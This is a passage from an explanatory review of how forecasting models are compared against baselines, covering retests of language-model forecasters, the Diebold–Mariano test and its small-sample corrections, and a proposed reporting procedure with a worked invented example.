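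With only 14 datasets, the test can easily miss a real difference between models, so a high p-value doesn't prove that they are equally good. Brigato and colleagues count a difference between two models as significant when one wins on at least 11 of the 14 datasets. A model that is better on 70% of all datasets would reach 11 wins only about 36% of the time. Among the 15 pairs, only their own model's win over iTransformer was significant, and luck alone would produce about one such result on average. The extended version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and reaches the same conclusion.

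Equal tuning doesn't remove every difference between models. In another paper titled *Position*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) found that TimeMixer's code gives each series a few parameters of its own, while iTransformer uses the same parameters for all series. They added series-specific parameters to iTransformer and removed them from TimeMixer. The table shows the squared errors for forecasts of electricity use 96 steps ahead.

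| Series-specific parameters | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Only in TimeMixer, as designed | 0.151 | 0.154 |
| In both | 0.151 | 0.139 |
| In neither | 0.180 | 0.154 |

TimeMixer is slightly ahead with the original designs, but iTransformer wins clearly whenever the two models are alike in this respect. The same reversal occurs on the weather data. The extra parameters don't always help, though, and they made iTransformer worse on the road traffic data.

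### Language models inside forecasting systems

*Time-LLM* (2023) is one of several recent systems that forecast by passing a time series through a language model. It cuts the series into segments, converts them into numbers similar to those that represent words, and feeds them to a language model whose weights stay fixed. A final layer turns the output into a forecast. Time-LLM had the best result in 36 of 40 comparisons with rivals that included DLinear and PatchTST. In a separate comparison with baselines that included auto-ARIMA, its squared error was over 22% lower than the second-best method's.

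Those wins don't show whether the language model was responsible. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* by changing three such systems in three ways. They removed the language model, replaced it with a single attention layer (the part of a transformer that weighs inputs against each other), or replaced it with one small transformer block. With 13 datasets and two error measures, each system had 26 comparisons.

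| System | Original was best | A simplified version was best |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 0 | 26 |
| CALF | 4 | 22 |
| OneFitsAll | 7 | 19 |

These counts make the language models look worse than they are, because each original competed with three simplified versions. If all four were equally good, the original would be best about 6.5 times out of 26, which is almost exactly OneFitsAll's result, so its language model seems to have made no difference. The evidence against Time-LLM is stronger, because removing only its language model lowered the error in 16 comparisons and raised it in 9, with one tie.

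Tan and colleagues also replaced the language models' learned weights with random ones and shuffled the input series, and neither change made an appreciable difference. The language models didn't help when only 10% of the training data was available, either. CALF has 180 million parameters with its language model and 8 million without it, and the simplified systems ran up to a thousand times faster.

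Tan and colleagues reran Time-LLM with the original code and settings, but their squared errors for the full system were higher than the published ones on all eight datasets in the Time-LLM paper. With its published errors, Time-LLM would have beaten every simplified version on six of the eight. The published figures may be hard to reproduce, but a rerun can also accidentally weaken the original model, just as an original paper can weaken its baselines.

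The main reply came from a different group, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026). In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, they argue that the earlier tests were too small, and that many used only part of the language model and trained on one dataset at a time. They trained their system on 55 datasets together, then tested it on held-out data from ten of these and on seven new datasets. The 62 datasets contain more than 8 billion observations. They used the whole of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and gave it a text description of each series.

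With GPT-2's weights fixed, the full system had the lowest error on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven unseen ones. Its squared error was 2% lower than that of the version without a language model on familiar datasets and 21% lower on unseen ones, based on the geometric mean of the error ratios. The 21% reduction shrinks to 12% without the NASDAQ dataset, where the language model cut the error by 60%.

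The version without GPT-2 is also a much smaller network, so these gains may come partly from size. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training a GPT-2 with random starting weights on the time series. Compared with that model, a GPT-2 that started with its language training and then trained on the same series had about 7% less error on familiar data and 6% less on unseen data, again as geometric means. This is the best estimate of what language training adds, though most of the improvement on unseen data comes from one dataset of wind measurements. The same comparison with fixed weights favours language training more, but a network with fixed random weights can't learn anything, mostly scrambles its input, and usually did worse than no network at all.

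Including a no-change forecast in the results table would also have helped readers judge the gain on exchange rates. Adding the fixed language model lowered the squared error from 0.385 to 0.332, or by 14%. In tests by Zeng and colleagues on the standard exchange-rate dataset, no-change forecasts had an average squared error of 0.344 over the same four horizons. If the two test periods match, the system without a language model did worse than repeating the last value, and the full system did only about 3% better.

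The disagreement isn't settled. *Chronicle* (2026), which introduces a model trained on text and time series together, still cites Tan and colleagues' findings as a reason not to attach a time series to an existing language model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed because the two studies followed different procedures. It recommends a test that uses the same datasets, horizons, data splits, preprocessing, tuning budgets and random seeds.

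Both studies also concern small, old language models built into a larger system. Qiu and colleagues found that a newer model, Qwen-3, didn't consistently improve the forecasts. Asking a current model directly for a forecast is a different method. In *WhatIf-Bench*, frontier language models used this way were the strongest forecasters.

### A researcher who corrected the baseline first

Sometimes the person who made the original claim also finds the stronger baseline. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (Lafrance, 2026) tests whether a model pretrained on tables can also classify images, sounds, text and molecules once other software has turned them into lists of numbers. The task is classification, not forecasting, but the baseline problem is the same.

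An early version of the benchmark compared the method with an untuned linear classifier and found gains of 41 percentage points on three audio datasets. These very large gains disappeared when Lafrance added XGBoost to the baselines, with 50 tuning trials on the same features. XGBoost can combine features in ways that a linear classifier can't, so the correction changed both the type of baseline and its tuning. We can't tell from the result which change mattered more.

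The method kept some of its advantage in the corrected comparison. It roughly matched the best baseline on 30 of 35 datasets and beat it by an average of 12.6 points on the other five, all of them audio. The way Lafrance chose among the method's variants also made a large difference. Picking the best variant by its test score gave a win or a tie on 94% of the datasets, compared with 77% when picking it on validation data, as a real user would have to.

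### Wins that survived

Kaggle is a website where companies post data and offer prizes for the best predictions. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviewed six of its forecasting contests and added no-change and seasonal naive forecasts to each one. The winners' errors were 27% to 74% below those of the better naive forecast. Kaggle decides the final ranking on data that entrants can't see, but the winner of a large contest may still have been lucky. Luck is a poor explanation for the 50th-placed entries, which also beat the better naive forecast in all six contests, by 11% to 71%.

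Bojer and Meldgaard also searched the contest forums for simpler methods. The winners' margins over those were much smaller.

| Contest | Margin over the better naive forecast | Simpler method | Margin over the simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales | 27% | Weighted average of two weeks from last year, adjusted for growth and warm days | 4% |
| Wikipedia page views | 27% | Medians of recent values, with a classical filter for steadier pages | 6% |
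| Rossmann store sales | 74% | Median for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status | 31% |

The simple Walmart method came third and the Wikipedia one came eighth. Most of the Rossmann winner's 74% improvement came from information that a seasonal naive forecast does not use. The median by store, weekday, year and promotion status had more than 60% less error than that forecast. A more elaborate rival, which combined classical forecasts with XGBoost, was only 11% behind the winner. So the wins in these three contests are real, but they look much larger against naive forecasts than they would against a good simple method.

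Many entrants in the top 25 never described their methods, so an even better simple forecast may have gone unreported. In one of the other contests, on Walmart sales in bad weather, entrants had to fill gaps in the sales records and could see the sales after each gap, so the task was not quite forecasting.

Complex models can also beat strong baselines on artificial data, depending on which patterns researchers build into it. Garcia and Remy (2026), in *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, generated their own data, so they knew the best possible forecast and could measure each model's correlation with it. One baseline was a lasso with its penalty chosen by cross-validation. When the target depended on a weighted sum of the features and noise was lowest, the lasso reached a correlation of 0.995 and the transformer 0.693. When one feature's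 effect changed direction with the sign of another, the transformer reached 0.493 and the lasso stayed near zero. With five kinds of effect mixed together, the lasso was best overall.

The transformer's win on the interaction between features is less convincing against the other baselines. Boosted trees can represent that interaction, but they received 2,000 inputs (20 features for each of ten series on each of ten days). The interaction involved only two features of the same series on the same day, so trees given only that series' 20 features for that day might have found it.

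For time series foundation models, *WhatIf-Bench* comes closest to a win that survived stronger baselines, but the improved baselines were regressions, not averaged statistical forecasts. In the marketplace study, by contrast, damped exponential smoothing won on Walmart's individual items. A convincing win would also need data that the foundation models hadn't seen in training. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built the TIME benchmark for this purpose from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and ranked 12 foundation models on it. But ranking foundation models against each other can't show whether the best of them beats a well-built statistical forecast.

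### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Moretti and colleagues write that forecasting research seems stuck in a loop where each positive result is quickly overturned by new evidence. The cases above fit that description, but they are not a random sample. Researchers are more likely to re-examine a result that is famous or looks suspicious, and a failed retest is easier to publish than a confirmation.

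Selective re-examination and publication can make failures look much more common than they are. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 papers each report a win, and 100 of those wins would disappear against a proper baseline. Other researchers re-examine 30% of those 100, because something about them looks wrong, but only 3% of the 900 sound ones. They publish 90% of the failures they find and 30% of the confirmations. Readers then see 27 failures and about eight confirmations, so 77% of the published re-examinations report a failure, although only 10% of the original wins would fail.

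Other kinds of selection hide failures. Nobody reruns most papers, and some can't be rerun because the code or data is missing. Researchers who discover a weak baseline before publication usually fix it or drop the project without telling anyone. Lafrance is unusual in describing the result that disappeared.

Researchers who retest published wins also make choices that can affect the result. Zeng and colleagues designed the linear models that won their comparison, and Tan and colleagues compared each system with three alternatives, any of which could beat it. Brigato and colleagues had less freedom to choose weak models because they took the top five from an existing leaderboard. Even so, results for five leading models on one benchmark are little evidence of how often wins fail elsewhere in forecasting. To estimate that, researchers would have to draw papers at random, rerun all of them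 and publish every result.

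## What should a fair comparison report?

Some of the wins that failed in retests would have looked doubtful from the start if the original papers had reported one more baseline. The missing baseline for the aftershock network was a logistic regression on a single stress measure, and for the early long-horizon transformers it was a linear model that forecast every step directly. Such baselines usually take little work to add, but readers also need enough detail to tell whether each one is fair.

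### A procedure and its reasons

1. Write down the claim before choosing baselines. A claim that users should switch to a new model requires rivals, and a claim that one component causes the gain requires a control without it. Researchers who decide afterwards can pick whichever claim the results happen to support.
2. Include a trivial floor, the best simple method for that kind of series, and a tuned rival with access to all the data that the new model uses. Without the rival, nobody can tell whether the gain comes from the model or from its data.
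3. Print the floor's error beside every model's error, at every horizon. Copying the last value can score almost perfectly, as the persistence-floor study found, and the better simple forecast can change from one horizon to the next.
4. List each model's features and state who ranked them, by what method and on which data. Give results for several values of k, including all the features, because the curves of error against k can cross.
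5. Run the proposed model under the baselines' feature and tuning budgets as well as its own. With a pretrained model this can be cheap. In *t0* (2026), researchers ran the same trained model on every task with its outside inputs and again without them, so the difference measures what the inputs contribute.
6. Give the package, version, settings, search ranges and number of tuning trials for every model, and print default and tuned results side by side. Methods differ so much in tunability that the winner may depend on which column a reader sees.
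7. Report how long each model actually ran. *Winning by Peeking* puts this first in its list of cheap checks, because a system that takes twice its time limit had a different budget, and its score won't reveal that.
8. Publish every forecast, so that others can add a baseline or test a difference without rerunning the models.

The simple method in step 2 depends on the series:

| Series | Simple method to include |
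|---|---|
| Price in a large market | Last value |
| Monthly average of a daily price | Last daily price |
| Fluctuates around a stable average | Weighted combination of last value and average |
| Regular seasons | Average for the same season over several years |
| Steady trend | Drift forecast |
| Mostly zeros | Always zero, or the distribution of recent values |
| Yes/no question | Base rate, or current market price |

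If several baselines could apply, researchers can keep the one that does best on the training data. Choosing it by its test error would give the baseline an advantage due to chance.

The description in step 4 has to cover validation data as well as test data. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026) describes a free forecasting application that once let users select features on the whole training period and then cross-validated models with those features. On pure noise, with 80 rows and 120 features, this gave an AUROC of 0.77. Selecting the features again in each round gave 0.42, close to chance. A reviewer noticed the fault and Gogas corrected it. The fault didn't involve the test data, so a user could truthfully have written "we never touched the test data" and still reported an inflated validation score.

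### The Diebold–Mariano test

A model can have a lower error than a baseline by luck. Forecasters usually check for this with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. The test uses only the two sets of errors, so it also works for forecasts from surveys or from models that nobody can inspect.

1. For each test date, subtract the new model's error from the baseline's. The error can be absolute, squared or any other measure, but it should be the one in the results table.
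2. Average these differences. A positive average favours the new model.
3. Estimate the standard error of the average, which is how much it would typically vary by chance.
4. Divide the average by its standard error. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the result will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time in a large sample.

For n test dates, a horizon of h and an average difference d̄, the statistic is

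DM = d̄ ÷ √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n]

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k dates apart. The covariances matter because long forecasts overlap. Two 12-month forecasts made a month apart cover eleven of the same months, so the same surprises affect both and their errors tend to be alike. As a result, 60 such errors provide much less evidence than 60 independent ones.

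In the five-day temperature example, the no-change forecast missed by 7, 1, −1, 1 and 5 degrees more than the other forecast. These differences have an average of 2.6 and a variance of 8.64. The standard error is √(8.64/5) = 1.31, so the statistic is 2.6/1.31 = 1.98, just above the threshold.

But five days are too few to use that threshold. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the standard correction, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold. The correction multiplies the statistic by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n] and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a higher threshold in small samples. In the example, the statistic falls to 1.77, the threshold rises to 2.78 and the p-value is 0.15. A skill score of 0.48 over five days could easily be luck.

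The formula can also give a negative estimate of the variance, which is impossible for a real variance and leaves the statistic without a value. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this often happens for forecasts several steps ahead. Giving smaller weights to the more distant covariances avoids the problem.

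### Persistent errors and huge samples

The test assumes that the error differences don't stay similar for long, but with simple baselines they often do. If inflation is below 2% for five years, a constant forecast of 2% is too high for five years, and those errors provide little more evidence than a single error would.

Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated the consequences. One forecast used an informative predictor but was always off by a constant, and the other always forecast the average. They set the constant to make the two equally accurate or to make the first better by a fixed amount. The table shows how often the test found a significant difference in 50 observations when its variance estimate allowed only for correlation between neighbouring dates.

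| Autocorrelation of the predictor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts equally accurate | 5.5% | 6.9% | 17.6% | 35.3% | 55.6% |
| First forecast better | 88.5% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 30.9% | 53.0% |

As the autocorrelation rises, the test first loses its ability to detect the better forecast and then starts to find differences that don't exist. At 0.95 it finds a difference about equally often whether or not there is one, so its result is worthless. Allowing for correlation at all lags reduces the rate of false findings at 0.95 to 28.4%, but lowers the detection rate at zero autocorrelation from 88.5% to 65.4%.

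Coroneo and Iacone also compared an autoregression for euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2% and a ten-year rolling average, over 44 quarters. Two quarters ahead, the mean squared errors were 0.35 for the autoregression, 1.42 for the constant and 1.02 for the rolling average, yet the test failed to reject equal accuracy at short horizons. A significant improvement can therefore be harder to show over a poor baseline than over one nearly as good as the forecast being tested, which is another reason to include the best simple method as well as a minimal baseline. Researchers should also check the error differences for autocorrelation before trusting the p-value.

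In very large samples, even tiny differences become statistically significant. If the errors are independent and equally variable, a test with 100 times as many of them can detect a difference one-tenth the size. Hewamalage and colleagues regard such findings as more reliable, not as a fault in the test. They are right about whether a difference exists, but a statistically significant 0.1% reduction in error may still be useless.

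Errors from many series are rarely independent, since a slow month affects most of a company's customers at once. A simple precaution is to average the differences in error between methods across series for each date, then test that single sequence. The sample size is then the number of dates, often only a few dozen.

Comparing many models raises the chance that one will appear better by luck. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 40%. Researchers can adjust the p-values for the number of tests or use a test that compares all the methods' ranks at once. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that adding poor methods to a rank comparison can hide real differences between the good ones.

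### What to print beside the p-value

A 95% interval for the difference shows its size and uncertainty. In the temperature example, the interval runs from −1.5 to 6.7 degrees, so the forecasts might have been slightly worse than no-change or much better. The forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* (2025) reports such intervals for every pair of models, using the bootstrap, which recomputes the scores on many random resamples.

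Reporting the number of series on which each model wins helps readers see whether a few series produced the whole gain. The count doesn't show how large the wins and losses are, so a model could win narrowly on 90% of series and lose badly on the rest. *t0* points out that a win rate against all the models on a leaderboard also changes whenever someone adds a model. A skill score against a fixed reference stays the same when models are added.

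If the data don't clearly show which of two models is better, a paper can put them in the same tier. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) recommends this for public leaderboards, most of which have only a few dozen datasets and can't reliably order their top ten models. A leaderboard with 2,554 series could do so if each series counts as independent evidence.

### Apparent wins in 4Cast Lab

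4Cast Lab automates several of these checks. It splits the data in time order, chooses a model by cross-validation within the training period and uses the test data once. It then runs a Diebold–Mariano test against the no-change forecast or the training average, whichever did better in training.

Gogas ran it on 59 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, with ten candidate models for each. The table shows the percentage of series with each outcome.

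| Outcome | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the test data beat the benchmark | 78% | 83% | 85% | 68% |
| Model chosen in training beat it | 69% | 69% | 61% | 36% |
| Model chosen in training beat it significantly | 44% | 47% | 39% | 8% |
| Model chosen in training was significantly worse | 5% | 7% | 8% | 17% |

More than a third of the apparent wins one month ahead were not significant, rising to about three quarters at 12 months. Choosing the model by its test error would also have nearly doubled the number of apparent wins at 12 months.

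Some of the non-significant wins were probably real. To estimate how often, Gogas ran the application on simulated series of 300 months, using the last 60 for testing. Some series were random walks, which no model can beat except by luck. In the others, a predictor explained 5% (a weak signal) or 30% (a strong one) of the variance of the monthly changes. The table shows how often the result would have counted as a success under each of four rules.

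| Rule | Random walks | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of at least 0.5 on the test data | 92–95% | 100% | 99% |
| Best of ten on the test data beats no-change | 32% | 49% | 87% |
| Model chosen in training beats no-change | 21–25% | 41% | 81% |
| The same, and the test is significant | 0–1% | 5% | 36% |

A high R² doesn't show forecasting skill here, because a model can follow a random walk closely without predicting any of its moves. The significance test nearly eliminates false successes but misses 64% of the strong signals, so a non-significant result after 60 months is weak evidence that a model is useless.

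The test is stricter than necessary in this setting. A model that uses the last value as an input could reproduce the no-change forecast, but it also has to estimate other coefficients. Even if their true values are zero, the estimates add noise and put the model at a disadvantage. The Clark–West test corrects for this and detected 85% of the strong signals. It also falsely indicated success on 7% of the random walks with unrelated predictors and 13% of those whose predictors were also random walks.

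The simulation also exposed a bug in another of the application's tests, which miscalculated the p-value when no model was ahead. That test had been reporting significant wins on 22% of one kind of random walk and 32% of the other. Anyone who writes evaluation code can run it on simulated random walks in the same way, and frequent wins are a reason to look for a leak or a bug.

A fair comparison should report the size of a difference as well as whether it is significant, because "no significant difference" can describe a model that did much worse. For US unemployment from April 2010 to August 2025, the models that the application chose had errors 9% to 35% larger than those of the no-change forecast, yet none of the differences was significant. A single jump in unemployment, from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020, dominated the errors.

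### The forecasting model card

A standard form would save readers from searching code for design details. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and includes a completed example for PatchTST, a transformer that cuts each series into segments.

| Field | What to state | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|
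| Input window | Number of past values the model reads | 336 |
| New series | Whether it can forecast series outside its training data, even with little history | Yes |
| Missing values | How to mark or fill them | Not needed |
| Shared parameters | Same parameters for all series (global), separate ones for each (local) or a mix (hybrid), and which are shared | Global |
| Preprocessing | Scaling and other transformations | Scaling of each series, then of each input |
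| Outside inputs | Calendar features, lagged variables and so on | None |
| Processing over time | Types of layers, and how time and memory grow with the length of the series | Segments, then transformer layers; cost grows with the square of the number of segments |
| Processing across series | Layers that link series, any map of their connections, and how cost grows with the number of series | None |

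Moretti and colleagues support the card by changing one design choice at a time. Besides the TimeMixer and iTransformer comparison, they tested a linear model on 21 weather variables. Giving each variable its own coefficients lowered the squared error from 0.174 to 0.144, better than any neural network in that comparison. On road traffic, where all the sensors measure the same thing, separate coefficients raised the error from 0.410 to 0.426.

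Inputs beyond the series itself can account for one model's entire advantage over another. As published, iTransformer uses calendar features and PatchTST doesn't. On solar power, iTransformer's squared error was 0.197, 12% lower than PatchTST's 0.225. When PatchTST received the same calendar features, its error fell to 0.196, about the same as iTransformer's.

iTransformer uses attention to let each series influence the others, but this made little difference to its accuracy. When Moretti and colleagues replaced attention with an ordinary layer that handles each series separately, the error for forecasts 96 steps ahead stayed about the same on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on solar power. Attention did help slightly with forecasts of electricity use 720 steps ahead.

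A paper about a pretrained model should show results both with and without outside inputs, such as calendar features, because they can raise or lower the error. When Chronos-2 was given only 96 past values, adding calendar features usually made its forecasts worse, and on one dataset its squared error rose from 0.919 to 5.667. With 720 past values, the same features lowered the error on that dataset from 0.342 to 0.314.

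The card describes a single model and has no field for the package version, the search ranges, the number of tuning trials or the data used to rank features, so a paper that compares models needs to report those separately.

Moretti and colleagues also argue that it isn't enough to rank whole systems on fair benchmarks, as ImageNet did for image recognition and the M competitions did for forecasting. They say such rankings are brittle and don't show which component helped. A fair ranking may well be enough for someone who only wants to know which system to use, but it isn't enough for a paper that credits its gain to a new type of layer.

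### What a small team can afford

The full procedure can require a lot of computation. In the invented example, suppose the researchers test three models with four values of k, 50 tuning trials plus the default settings, and 36 monthly cutoffs. That takes 3 × 4 × 51 × 36 = 22,032 model fits. If reviewers required this of everyone, many small teams would be unable to comply, though large laboratories could.

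Most of that computation comes from repeating the tuning at every cutoff. Tuning once, on data from before the first cutoff, and testing only k = 50 and k = 500 takes 300 fits. Refitting the default and tuned versions at all 36 cutoffs takes another 432, for a total of 732, or about 3% of the full number. The settings may become outdated over the test period, but this disadvantages every model equally.

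A small team could reasonably report the following:

- a no-change forecast and one better simple method, at every horizon
- one strong rival with all the features, at default settings and after 50 tuning trials
- the new model with its own set-up, and again with the features and settings budget of the weakest baseline
- the average difference from the best simple method and from the tuned rival, each with a 95% interval, and the number of series won
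- a plain text file with versions, settings, search ranges and running times
- the result of running the same code on simulated random walks

The simple forecasts take seconds to run, and a language model can now write a decent competing model in half an hour. Comparing the new model with these is enough to support a claim that it is worth using, but explaining why it works requires more controls.

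Leaving out a slow model can be reasonable if the paper explains why. The marketplace study, *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, dropped one version of Chronos from one of its checks because it took about fifty times longer per series than any other foundation model. That version had ranked twentieth of 25, so leaving it out was unlikely to affect the conclusion.

### The invented example as a full table

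The numbers below are invented and separate from those used earlier to illustrate crossing curves. They are mean absolute errors for forecasts one month ahead, scaled so that the random forest in the original paper has an error of 100.

| Model | 50 features, default | 50 features, tuned | 500 features, default | 500 features, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 99 | 96 | 93 | 88 |
| Random forest | 100 | 98 | 94 | 91 |
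| Ridge regression | 104 | 103 | 109 | 95 |

The original paper reported only the 88, the 100 and the 104. We can break down the 12-point drop from 100 to 88 by starting with the published random forest and changing the features, the tuning and the model one at a time. In that order, the features lower the error by 6 points, the tuning by 3 and the new model by 3. Other orders divide the 12 points differently, because tuning helps more with all 500 features and the new model gains more than the random forest from both the features and the tuning.

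| Source of the gain | Changed first | Changed last | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Tuning | 2 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Model | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

Averaging over the orders is only a convention, but the model's share is small in every order. For someone choosing between the two methods, the relevant comparison is 88 against 91, a 3% reduction.

The simple methods and the longer horizon also change the picture.

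| Forecast | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 115 | 130 |
| Same month last year | 130 | 130 |
| Weighted combination of last month's value and the average for the calendar month | 97 | 112 |
| Random forest, 500 features, tuned | 91 | 110 |
| New model, 500 features, tuned | 88 | 110 |

The first two rows are the same forecast at the twelve-month horizon. At one month, the weighted combination beats the published random forest, which suggests that the 50 features did not include last month's value.

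The researchers average the differences over the 200 regions for each of the 36 test months, then test them. The new model leads the weighted combination by 9 points (95% interval 4 to 14) and the tuned random forest by 3 points (95% interval −1 to 7, p = 0.14). It has a lower error than the random forest in 118 of the 200 regions.

The paper's abstract could then say: "One month ahead, our model had 9% less error than the best simple method and 3% less than a tuned random forest with the same features, though the 3% difference was not significant. Twelve months ahead, our model was no more accurate than the random forest."
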